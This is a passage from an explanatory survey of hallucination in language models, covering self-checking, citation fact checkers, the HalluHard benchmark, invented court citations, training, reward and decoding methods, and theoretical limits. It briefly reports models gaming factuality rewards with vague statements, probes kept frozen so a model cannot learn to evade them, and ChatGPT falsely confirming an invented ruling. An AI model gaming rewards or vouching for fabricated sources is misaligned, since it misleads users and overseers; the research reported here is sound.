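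2. **Plan.** It reads the draft and writes a question to test each claim, here "Who wrote this paper?" for each title.
3. **Answer.** It answers each question in a separate prompt that doesn't contain the draft. It names Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li for the first paper, and Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton for the second.
4. **Revise.** It compares these answers with the draft and removes the second paper.

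This can work because the two questions draw on different associations. A request for a paper by Karpathy leads the model to famous papers in his field, while the title of the ImageNet paper leads it to the paper's authors, whose names appear next to the title across the web. The form of the question also matters, because asking "Did Karpathy write this?" makes the model more likely to say yes.

The separate prompts keep the draft's mistakes from influencing the answers. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again in later replies in the same conversation.

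However, a model that checks itself has only its own training to draw on. If a paper doesn't exist, asking the model who wrote it may produce an invented author. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the rulings it had given him was real. ChatGPT said it was, but the ruling didn't exist, and the judge fined the lawyer, a colleague and their firm $5,000. Searching a legal database at the third stage would have shown that the ruling was invented.

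Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times and compare the answers, as semantic entropy does. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2024), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues applied this idea to citations by repeatedly asking a model who wrote a title it had produced. A model tends to name the same people each time for a real paper and different people for an invented one. For example, if ChatGPT had listed "The Hubris of the Stratosphere" as a published work, asking three times who wrote it might have produced three different answers.

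This method needs no database, but it can miss an invented paper if the model attaches the same famous name to it every time. It can also reject good answers, which is why the two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues tested lowered accuracy on ordinary questions.

### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer can be mostly right, so many checkers first split it into small claims. For example, the sentence "SimpleQA, published in 2024, has 4,326 questions and covers time-sensitive knowledge" makes three claims, and only the last is false.

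One widely used checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), uses a language model to split a response into claims. For each claim, the model writes five Google queries in turn, reading the results of each before writing the next, and then decides whether the evidence supports the claim. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE uses only the snippets on the results page. It can therefore reject a true claim whose support is in a table or a footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

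Their own checker opens the sources. In each of up to five rounds, it finds five candidates and typically reads up to two web pages and one PDF. It splits the text into blocks and uses embeddings to select the most relevant 1,500 words or so. A language model then checks separately whether the cited source exists and is cited correctly, and whether the source supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

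The checker is a retrieval system, so it can also find the wrong passage or misread the right one. To see how often this happens, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students spend about ten hours judging more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. The table shows how often each pair of judges agreed.

| Judges compared | Is the reference correct? | Does it support the claim? |
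|---|---|---|
| The two students | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker and the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search and the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE and the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three programs were good at checking references and worse at checking support. HalluHard's checker did best on support, but it beat SAFE by only about seven claims. It disagreed with the students on roughly one claim in eight. The study doesn't cover law or medicine, where the checker's accuracy might differ.

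A developer could run a checker like this before showing an answer, and delete or rewrite whatever fails. The searches cost about 11 cents for ten answers, and running the model that reads the results costs more. The user would also have to wait for the check.

### How HalluHard tests models

Fan and colleagues built the checker to grade models on HalluHard, a test with 950 starting questions, 250 each on law, academic research and medicine, and 200 on programming. Many of the legal questions resemble exam questions. In one, a mechanic is accused of assault, and the model has to say whether a court would admit a witness's testimony that the mechanic had said, the night before, that he was about to visit his mother in a distant city. The research questions come from papers published by 2023, half of them little known, with 5 to 30 citations, and half with more than 1,000. The medical questions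 come from published guidelines.

After the model answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question, then another. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources in the text. For the programming questions, the checker looks for errors such as software packages that don't exist or functions that a real package doesn't have.

To save money, Fan and colleagues scored each model on 100 starting questions each in law, research and medicine, and checked five claims from each reply, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject. For programming, they used all 200 questions and checked all 600 replies.

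The hallucination rate in law, research and medicine is the share of checked claims that fail. In programming it is the share of replies with at least one invented item, so the overall average combines two different measures. Even a true statement counts as a hallucination if it has the wrong source, because the test measures whether the source backs the statement.

### Scores with and without search

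The paper, from February 2026, gives these hallucination rates for the two models tested both ways:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medicine | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
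| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and reduced GPT-5.2's by a little under a third. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* rounds both models' rates with search to about 30%, which understates GPT-5.2's rate.

The rate went up with search in two cases, GPT-5.2 in law and Claude in programming. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance, given how many claims and replies were checked. They suggest that search didn't help in those cases, but they don't show that it did harm.

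How often a model hallucinates without search depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*, GPT-5-thinking has a hallucination rate of 3.7% on FActScore, a test that splits long answers into separate facts. With search, the rate falls to 1.0%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*. On HalluHard, the same model's rate without search is 64.8%.

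These results are compatible. Tests of long answers often use subjects that the web covers thoroughly, so the facts appear many times in a model's training data. HalluHard requires details that may appear only in the full text of one paper, with a source for each. On FActScore, search prevents fewer than 3 errors per 100 facts for GPT-5-thinking because the model makes so few errors without it.

More reasoning was an unreliable substitute for search. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting, but the medium setting did worse than the low one. Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting tested. Models that reason more also tend to write longer answers with more references, which creates more chances for error.

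Hallucination rates also changed over the course of a conversation. In the subjects that require citations, they tended to rise in later replies, partly because models reused their own bad references, but in programming they fell. Programming conversations often start with a request to build something and end with a request to fix one function, which gives the model fewer chances to make things up.

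### Real papers, unsupported claims

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the reference itself was wrong. Subtracting that figure from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but go beyond it or contradict it.

| Model | Reference wrong or invented | Reference correct, claim unsupported | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
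| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed more than three quarters of the bad references in both models. But it hardly changed the share of GPT-5.2's claims that cite a real source for something the source doesn't support. Such claims made up 63% of the model's hallucinations without search and 88% with it.

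One likely reason is that the models couldn't open PDF files from their search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might see only a title and summary and fill in the rest. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedias and similar pages, which it could read in full, so Claude's better score may partly reflect easier sources. Those sources might be enough for a student, but not for a researcher who wants the original paper. A tool that reads PDFs could reduce these errors considerably, and newer systems may already do better than the two models in the table.

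Fan and colleagues also asked models 350 short questions about obscure or made-up things, without requiring the long answers that HalluHard does. Models were more likely to decline to answer when a paper or artwork was entirely made up than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to prompt a guess, but too little to make the guess correct. Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name suppressed the model's tendency to decline.

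A test that asks about fake papers can make the models look safer than they are. Most people who want citations ask for support for a point in a specialised field, where the model has some information and a strong tendency to answer.

### Why courts keep finding invented cases

Search makes invented references much rarer, but courts are finding more of them. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-invented citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had cited 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

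The number of court documents with invented references can rise even as models improve, because it also depends on how many people use AI to write these documents and how many of them check the results. Suppose a model invents one reference in a thousand. If errors were independent, a document with 20 unchecked references would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one invented reference, so about 1,000 of every 50,000 such documents would contain one. If the error rate halved but the number of documents grew tenfold, the total would rise to about 5,000.

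The tracker's figure is also a running total, so it can never go down, and it includes documents written with older models. Some lawyers probably still use a chatbot without search. Judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look for invented cases, and are likely to catch some that they would once have missed. The tracker doesn't record how many references people took from models, which one would need to know to tell whether models are getting better or worse at citations.

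In past tests, specialised legal tools didn't remove the risk either. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that retrieve real legal documents. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of questions, counting answers that cited a real source for something it didn't support. These were 2024 products, so the figures are weak evidence about the tools lawyers use now.

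Invented court cases are among the easiest hallucinations to catch. A citation to a US ruling normally identifies where it was published, so a program can look up each citation before a lawyer files the document. It could also search each ruling for the words quoted from it. These two checks would probably have caught the 15 cases and the eight quotations.

They wouldn't catch a real ruling cited for something the court never decided. Somebody has to read the ruling to find that error. A count of invented citations leaves such errors out, although on HalluHard's research questions GPT-5.2 with search made the equivalent mistake about seven times as often as it gave a wrong or invented reference.

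## Reducing hallucination by changing the model

Checking catches false claims after a model has written them. Developers can also try to make the model write fewer of them, by changing how they train it or by altering its calculations while it writes. Some of these methods help a model recall a fact it has learned, and others make it decline questions it can't answer. If nobody has written about a subject, a model asked for a citation can avoid giving a false one only by declining.

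### Training on unknown facts

People or other models write the sample answers that developers use for fine-tuning, so these answers often contain facts that the model being tuned didn't learn in pretraining. Several researchers suspected that copying such answers teaches a model to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this with Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model many short factual questions, 170 times each, and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. Then they fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested them on other questions. After long training on unknown facts alone, a copy correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the original model had reliably got right, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained on facts the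 original model knew well.

The damage came late in training, because the model learned unknown facts more slowly than known ones. When the researchers stopped training as soon as accuracy peaked on a separate set of questions, the copy trained on unknown facts still correctly answered 95.6% of the questions about well-known facts.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning a habit of answering without knowledge. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found a different cause, at least for facts that a model forgets. They taught a small Qwen model which countries various made-up places were in. Some of the names were assembled from real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others were random codes. The model learned both sets completely. Learning a million places with realistic names lowered its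 accuracy on real facts by 39 points, while learning places with random codes never lowered it by more than 4. If the model had only been learning to answer without knowledge, both sets should have done similar harm.

Their explanation is that a network represents similar names in similar ways, so a change to one affects the others. Roughly,

effect on an old fact = push from the new fact × similarity of the two names

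where the similarity is between the network's internal representations. Teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. When the researchers mixed random characters into the made-up names, forgetting fell along with similarity. With 10,000 places, it was 10.3 points for the fully name-like ones, 7.2 and 3.8 for two kinds of mixture, and 2.1 for the random codes.

One remedy is to train only the network's attention layers. In a test, a model trained this way learned how to answer the questions but almost none of the new facts. Its accuracy on old facts was 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning. If the model also needs to learn the new facts, developers can use self-distillation, which penalises the model when its probabilities drift from those of an earlier copy. This cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 percentage points to 2, and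 the model still learned nearly all the new ones.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) describe a related symptom in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*. After learning new facts, a model gave less weight to the name in a question and more to the words around it. Adding a few known facts near the end of training largely reversed this.

The experiments by Gekhman and Kaplan mainly concern facts that a model has already learned. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) looked at long answers, including biographies of people about whom a model may have learned very little. Before fine-tuning, their method edits each sample answer to fit the model:

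1. A stronger model splits the answer into claims and writes five questions about each factual one.
2. The pretrained model answers each question twice.
3. A claim stays if the answers to at least two questions support it and the answers to no more than two contradict it.
4. The stronger model rewrites the sample without the other claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little is left.

They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning by asking a small Qwen model for biographies of 500 people. The share of claims that the evidence supported rose from 36% to 56%. The number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, partly because the model declined to write 252 biographies, up from 4. Based on these figures, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Training the model on its own unedited answers didn't help, because those answers contained its mistakes.

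### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

Becker and colleagues also varied the share of facts in the training answers that the model didn't know, while keeping the number of refusals at 302. When the answers contained only known facts, the model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies. When half the facts were unknown, it declined only 13, so the refusal examples had little effect when other examples stated facts the model hadn't learned.

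The sample replies used to train a model have to suit that model. It learns to withhold answers it could give if the sample reply to a question it can answer is "I don't know", and it learns to guess if the sample gives an answer it couldn't have produced. A developer can ask the model each question many times before training, then replace the sample answer with "I don't know" only where the model keeps failing.

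Gekhman and colleagues did this with a training set in which half the facts were unknown to the model. The resulting model answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. A model trained on the original labels answered every question and got 43.0% right. Wrong answers therefore fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, and right answers from 43% to about 36%. The test questions were new to the model, so it presumably relied on some internal signal of whether it could answer correctly, like those that probes detect.

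### Rewarding right answers, or penalising wrong ones

A common version of reinforcement learning samples a group of answers to the same question and makes those that beat the group's average more likely. Each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a group consists of one wrong answer and one "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else loses 1, both replies score −1 and the model learns nothing from the comparison. If "I don't know" earns 0 instead, the average is −0.5, so abstaining has an advantage of 1 and the wrong answer −1. In a group with one right answer and one "I don't know", the average is 0.5 and abstaining is at a disadvantage. A model can therefore learn from the same reward to answer some questions and decline others.

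In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two rewards. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on one set of questions and tested it on four, without giving it any documents. The table shows the average results for each reward and for two kinds of ordinary fine-tuning.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
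| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Reward that also separates "I don't know" from wrong answers | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The last two rows compare similar models trained under different scoring rules, which is a small version of the test needed for the scoring account of hallucination. Changing the score for "I don't know" cut wrong answers by two thirds, but it also lowered right answers by about 6 points. This is strong evidence that scoring can make a model guess. It doesn't show how much public leaderboards influence developers, because the researchers applied the scores directly.

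The model trained with "I don't know" labels declined almost as many questions as the last model, but only 37% of its answers were right, about the same as the original model and below the last model's 60%. A model can learn to decline often without learning which questions to decline. Fine-tuning itself caused part of the problem, since training a model to copy correct answers without any special labels lowered accuracy further, to 25%.

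A developer can adjust a model's caution by changing the reward for abstaining, *r*. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above (1 + *r*)/2. That threshold is 25% for *r* = −0.5, 50% for *r* = 0 and 75% for *r* = 0.5. In a test where the model also received documents, wrong answers fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then 15.8% as *r* rose through these values.

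Wei and colleagues recommend *r* = 0, but they scored the results by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which also gives an abstention 0 points. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the model trained with *r* = 0.5 does better, with 51.6 points to 49.2.

Training with a fixed reward can also lead a model to decline every question. *KARL* (2026), which proposes an alternative, explains that early in training, many groups of replies contain only wrong answers and abstentions, so abstaining earns the higher reward in each of them. If the model starts to abstain every time, all the replies in a group earn the same reward, and training can no longer correct the problem.

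### Using fact checkers and probes as rewards

A program can check the answer to a short question by looking it up, but a long answer such as a biography needs a fact checker. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out that the usual checkers are too slow for reinforcement learning, which has to score a great many answers. Asking a language model to judge long answers unaided doesn't solve this, because the judge may hallucinate too.

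In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) made checking faster by collecting web pages for each question before training. A second model compares the whole answer with the most relevant passages. The reward is 1 if this checker finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. The checker is needed only during training, and afterwards the model answers from memory.

For Qwen3-8B, the share of false claims in long answers fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, and the share of wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, almost entirely because they contained fewer false claims. The average number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

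Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the share of claims that the evidence supported. This lowered the false share of long answers almost as far, to 40.6%, but the model learned to write statements that were true but vague or irrelevant. With the all-or-nothing reward, the model learned to give very short answers unless the researchers strongly penalised drift from the original model. A reward for general quality, as judged by a language model, raised the false share to 65.4%, much as training on customer satisfaction had made the shopping assistant less truthful.

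A checker that looks only for contradictions could also miss an invented citation, since people rarely write online that a paper doesn't exist. A checker that required supporting evidence would catch it, but would also reject true claims whenever the search failed to find their source.

Another way to save time is to avoid searching during training. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses searches beforehand to build checklists of facts and to train a small model that estimates whether claims are true. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire instead used a model's internal activity. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web to check claims made by Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activity. When a probe flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it, and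 further probes scored the retractions and corrections.

Computing the rewards with probes for 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for having Gemini check everything by searching. The researchers ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, whose activity the training couldn't change. This kept the model from learning to produce errors the probes missed instead of becoming more truthful.

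The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%, but the newly trained model writing on its own accounts for only 10 of those percentage points. Another 35 come from inserting the corrections into the answer as the model writes, which makes the rest of the answer more accurate, and 13 come from the corrections themselves. Most of the benefit therefore depends on running the probes whenever someone uses the model. Even then, the probes catch only 56% of the hallucinations, and the model handles 42% of those badly. Gemini also graded the final results, so its consistent errors could have affected both the training and the test.

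### Contrasting two predictions

Other methods change how a model picks each token, without retraining it. Yung-Sung Chuang and colleagues introduced one such method, DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers"), in 2023. It relies on the observation that factual knowledge tends to affect a model's predictions in its later layers, while earlier layers give more weight to words that merely sound likely.

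Suppose someone asks for the capital of Washington State, and the model is choosing between two tokens. The probabilities here are invented:

| Token | Early layer | Last layer | Last ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Olympia | 5% | 40% | 8 |

Ordinary decoding favours Seattle, the state's best-known city. DoLa scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio in the last column, then turns the scores into probabilities. Olympia gets 8/9, or 89%, and Seattle gets 11%. At each step, DoLa uses the early layer that differs most from the final layer.

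Ratios alone could favour absurd tokens, because a token that rose from 0.001% to 0.1% would have a ratio of 100. DoLa therefore excludes tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability in the last layer, which here means less than 5%.

On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, DoLa improved Llama models' scores by 12 to 17 percentage points while slowing them by only a few per cent. The models were from 2023, so the gain may be smaller now. The method suits errors like the model's answer that Italy hosted the 2006 World Cup, where the right answer is available but a better-known one displaces it. It can't help if the right answer has almost no probability, and it doesn't encourage the model to say "I don't know".

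Visual contrastive decoding, which Sicong Leng and colleagues also introduced in 2023, applies a similar idea to models that answer questions about pictures. The program runs the model once with the clear picture and once with a copy blurred by random noise. Whatever the model predicts from the noisy copy mostly reflects what such pictures usually contain. The program weakens those predictions:

new score = (1 + *α*) × score with the clear picture − *α* × score with the noisy one

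For example, suppose a photograph shows a desk with a keyboard but no mouse, and the user asks whether there is a mouse. The model might give "yes" a probability of 55% with the clear picture and 80% with the noisy one, because most desks with a keyboard also have a mouse. With *α* = 1, the new probability of "yes" is proportional to 0.55²/0.8 and that of "no" to 0.45²/0.2, so "no" becomes the more likely answer, with a probability of 73%.

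The second run roughly doubles the computation, and its benefit is disputed. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025), by Hao Yin and colleagues, argues that such methods scored well on the standard yes-or-no test largely because they shifted the overall balance between "yes" and "no" answers, and because their cut-off for unlikely tokens made the model pick its top answer more often. A shift towards "no" would correct the answer about the mouse without making the model any better at reading the picture.

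### Steering towards true answers

Kenneth Li and colleagues published a well-known version of activation steering, called inference-time intervention, in 2023. They gave a model questions with true and false answers and recorded the output of every attention head. For each head, they trained a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart, and selected the heads whose probes did best. A head's direction is its average output on true answers minus its average on false ones. As the model writes each token, the program changes the selected heads' outputs:

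new output = old output + *α* × *σ* × direction

Here the direction has length 1, *σ* is how much the head's output normally varies along it, and *α* sets the strength. If *α* is too small, little changes, and if it is too large, the text gets worse.

This raised the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, an early chatbot based on Llama. The test counts "I have no comment" as truthful, so a model can raise its score by evading questions as well as by answering them correctly. Later gains on ordinary trivia have been smaller. When Glazer and colleagues steered two models away from creative writing, accuracy rose by only 4 to 5 percentage points.

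A direction may also stop working when the subject or the conversation changes. Lampinen and colleagues found that a direction for truth could reverse after a model had role-played. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) cites inference-time intervention as evidence that internal activity carries usable information about truth, but uses that information as a reward in training, so the model can keep what it has learned without anyone adjusting its activity later.

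### Access, cost and the errors that remain

| Method | Access needed | Main cost | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting training answers to what the model knows | Weights and training data | Questioning the model about every claim | Mistakes from pretraining |
| "I don't know" labels | Weights and questions with known answers | Many trial answers per question | Wrong answers it gives confidently |
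| Reward with an answer key | Weights and an answer key | Sampling and scoring groups of answers | Errors in long answers, which no key covers |
| Reward from a fact checker | Weights, documents and a second model | Checking every trial answer | False claims the documents don't contradict |
| Reward from probes | Weights, internal activity and checked examples | Labelling examples, then running the probes | Errors the probes miss |
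| DoLa | Predictions from early layers | Slightly slower answers | Facts the model never learned |
| Visual contrastive decoding | Token scores and the picture | A second run of the model | Details it misreads in the clear picture |
| Steering | Internal activity | Finding the direction, then very little | Cases where the direction doesn't apply |

Someone who uses a chatbot through a website can't apply any of these methods. A company that runs an open model on its own computers can use all of them, and would probably start with the last three, since they need no retraining. Reinforcement learning costs more, but there is better evidence that it helps with questions the model can't answer, because it can directly reward the model for saying so.

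Mistakes that a model makes confidently and consistently are the hardest to remove. If a model learned the wrong year for a bridge from many web pages, a test of what it "knows" will count that year as known, and the model's internal activity may look the same as it does for a true fact. A fact checker can penalise the answer in training, but only if the training questions include one about the bridge.

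### What developers report

Developers publish results in system cards, documents that accompany new models, but seldom explain which methods produced those results. In its GPT-5 system card, from August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained the models both to browse effectively and to hallucinate less when they rely on memory, but it didn't explain how it did so.

OpenAI tests its models on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and a second model with web access grades the answers. Aigazine reports these results from the card for GPT-5.2:

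| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

Aigazine's headline figure of a 30 to 40% improvement fairly summarizes the change from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.1 had done worse than GPT-5. The share of answers with a major error was only about a fifth lower for GPT-5.2 than for GPT-5. The rates were also low partly because the prompts were everyday ones, since GPT-5.2 did far worse on HalluHard, even with search.

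Claude Mythos Preview answered 60.1% of a set of hard factual questions correctly, compared with 41% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Anthropic's card for the model, as reported in the digest *Honesty & Hallucinations*. It was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves about 27% wrong. It therefore declined fewer than a third of the questions it couldn't answer correctly, and the improvement over Opus 4.6 may come more from knowledge than from caution.

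Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro answered 72.1% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA. But Artificial Analysis measured its hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience at 88%, so it nearly always guessed when it didn't know the answer. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate at its medium setting was 4%. The test had changed in the meantime, but not enough to explain the drop, so Google has evidently found a way to make a model decline to answer.

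Meta has been more open about one method. Gekhman and colleagues note that the company made sure Llama 3's fine-tuning examples matched what the model had learned in pretraining.

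## What is lost when hallucination is suppressed

Suppressing hallucination can make a model withhold correct answers, write more monotonously or do worse at unrelated tasks, so a low hallucination rate means little unless these losses are also known. Some of the loss comes from caution itself, because a model that is unsure of its answers can't drop its wrong guesses without also dropping some right ones. The rest comes from crude methods and could be avoided with better ones. Theorists have tried to work out how much of the loss is unavoidable.

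### Writing only what is valid, and all of it

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe generation as a game:

1. Both players have a list of possible "languages", each an infinite set of strings. An opponent secretly picks one. Strings in that language are valid, and any other string is a hallucination.
2. The opponent reveals valid strings one at a time, in any order, and must eventually reveal them all.
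3. After each one, the generator produces a string that the opponent hasn't shown yet. Nobody tells the generator whether its string is valid.
4. The generator wins if, from some point on, all its strings are valid.

They proved that one algorithm can win with any list of languages, even an endless one. This was surprising because Mark Gold and Dana Angluin had shown decades earlier that, for many such lists, no algorithm can work out which language the opponent picked.

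Whole numbers can stand in for strings. Suppose the possible languages are "all whole numbers from −1 up", "from −2 up", "from −3 up" and so on, plus "all whole numbers". If the lowest number the opponent has shown is −5, every number above −5 is certainly valid. A generator that keeps to those numbers never makes a mistake, even without identifying the true language. But if the true language is "all whole numbers", −6 is valid too, and this generator won't produce it. A generator that does produce −6 hallucinates if the true language is "from −5 up".

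*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) asks whether a generator could eventually avoid every invalid string and still be able to produce every valid one. In the number game it can't. Suppose a generator could do both. The opponent shows −5, −4, −3 and so on until the generator's range (everything it might produce) matches "from −5 up". This must happen, since that may be the true language. Then the opponent reveals −6, waits for the range to match "from −6 up", reveals −7, and so on forever. The opponent thus reveals every whole number, so the true language is "all whole numbers", but the generator's range kept leaving some of them out.

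Kalavasis and colleagues proved a similar result for every list on which Gold and Angluin's task is impossible. Their result covers any program that writes one token at a time, and it holds even if the examples are drawn at random rather than chosen by an opponent.

The result depends on the generator seeing only valid examples. If it also sees strings labelled invalid, it can avoid errors and cover everything, for any list. In the number game, it could start with "all whole numbers" and narrow its range once someone marked −6 as invalid. Kalavasis and colleagues take this as a theoretical argument for post-training, which can show a model what not to write. It also helps if the generator can check whether a string is valid, much as a chatbot can search a library catalogue. *Language Generation in the Limit: Noise, Loss, and Feedback* (2025) proves that such checks let a generator succeed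 with some collections of languages where it would otherwise fail.

Abstaining keeps a model's output valid but can narrow its range. Kalavasis and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that writes only "I am a language model" and so never hallucinates. Imamura found the same trade-off in arithmetic, where a program that never errs has to decline some questions that have answers.

### How much breadth does validity cost?

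A generator that doesn't cover every valid string may still cover many of them. *Density Measures for Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) presents an algorithm that eventually stops making errors and whose strings still make up a positive share of the true language. Kleinberg and Wei later raised the guaranteed share to half. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the opponent can reveal about half of the valid strings before the generator produces them.

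A model can cover a large share of a language overall and still neglect one subject. Kleinberg and Wei (2026), in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation*, therefore require good coverage in every large region of the language. If strings are represented as points in a space of two or more dimensions, as they are with embeddings, there may be no best generator. A generator that does as well as possible if one language is the true one may have to do worse if another is, so its designer has to choose which language to favour.

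Tolerating errors doesn't always increase breadth either, even in theory. In *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) construct a collection of languages that a generator can handle with only finitely many errors, but only by covering a vanishing share of the true language. Allowing unlimited hallucination doesn't increase that share.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, reach a bleaker conclusion in the setting of Kalai and Vempala's calibration theorem. They define innovation as the probability that a model produces a statement that wasn't in its training data, and prove that a model with any innovation hallucinates with high probability. Only a model that repeats its training data would be safe. But they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it rules out learning by example. A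 model that had read a million sums would have no reason to prefer "3,712 + 5 = 3,717" to "3,712 + 5 = 9".

The theorems show that some loss is unavoidable for an ideal generator under harsh conditions, but not how much a real model loses when a particular method is used to suppress hallucination.

### Three methods tested on code and stories

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (December 2025), Banerjee and colleagues measured how three methods of reducing hallucination affect creativity. They applied Chain-of-Verification, DoLa and retrieval to Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and expected all three methods to make the models less creative.

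One test used 199 programming-contest problems, with up to five programming techniques banned. The score for divergent thinking is the share of techniques in a model's program that don't appear in any of about 30 human solutions to the same problem. In the other test, the models revised stories to meet between 7 and 39 requirements, and the score depends on how rarely the text repeats a run of two, three or four words. The table shows how the scores changed when the same models used the method.

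| Method | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-Verification | −3% to +12.5% | +2% to +8% |
| DoLa | −2.5% to +3%, mostly below 0 | −8% to −2% |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

Chain-of-Verification mostly raised divergent thinking, DoLa mostly lowered it, and retrieval had no consistent effect. The changes were small, since a 12.5% rise takes a score of 0.20 only to 0.225. The largest rise and the largest fall both occurred in the smallest model. The methods hardly affected how well the models solved the problems or met the story requirements.

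The measures of creativity are also weak. The code score rewards an unusual technique even if the program doesn't work. A dull story can score well by never repeating a phrase, and shorter stories have fewer phrases to repeat. The researchers also didn't report whether the methods reduced hallucination in these experiments, so the results don't show how much creativity is lost for a given gain in accuracy. Retrieval was unlikely to help, because it searched coding tutorials and documentation, while the problems were written as little stories.

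Banerjee and colleagues suggest that Chain-of-Verification helps because questioning a draft makes the model consider alternatives. Simply writing a second draft might do the same, and they didn't test which part of the procedure mattered.

They have better evidence about DoLa, which works by subtracting the predictions of a model's early layers. They found with probes that these layers best predicted a creative program. When they instead strengthened the five layers most linked to creativity and weakened the five least linked to it, divergent thinking improved and the models still solved the problems about as well. DoLa may therefore reduce divergent thinking because it subtracts the early layers' predictions, not because it makes models more accurate. The same could be true of steering. When Glazer and colleagues steered two small models away from creative writing, the models also did worse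 on two tests of divergent thinking.

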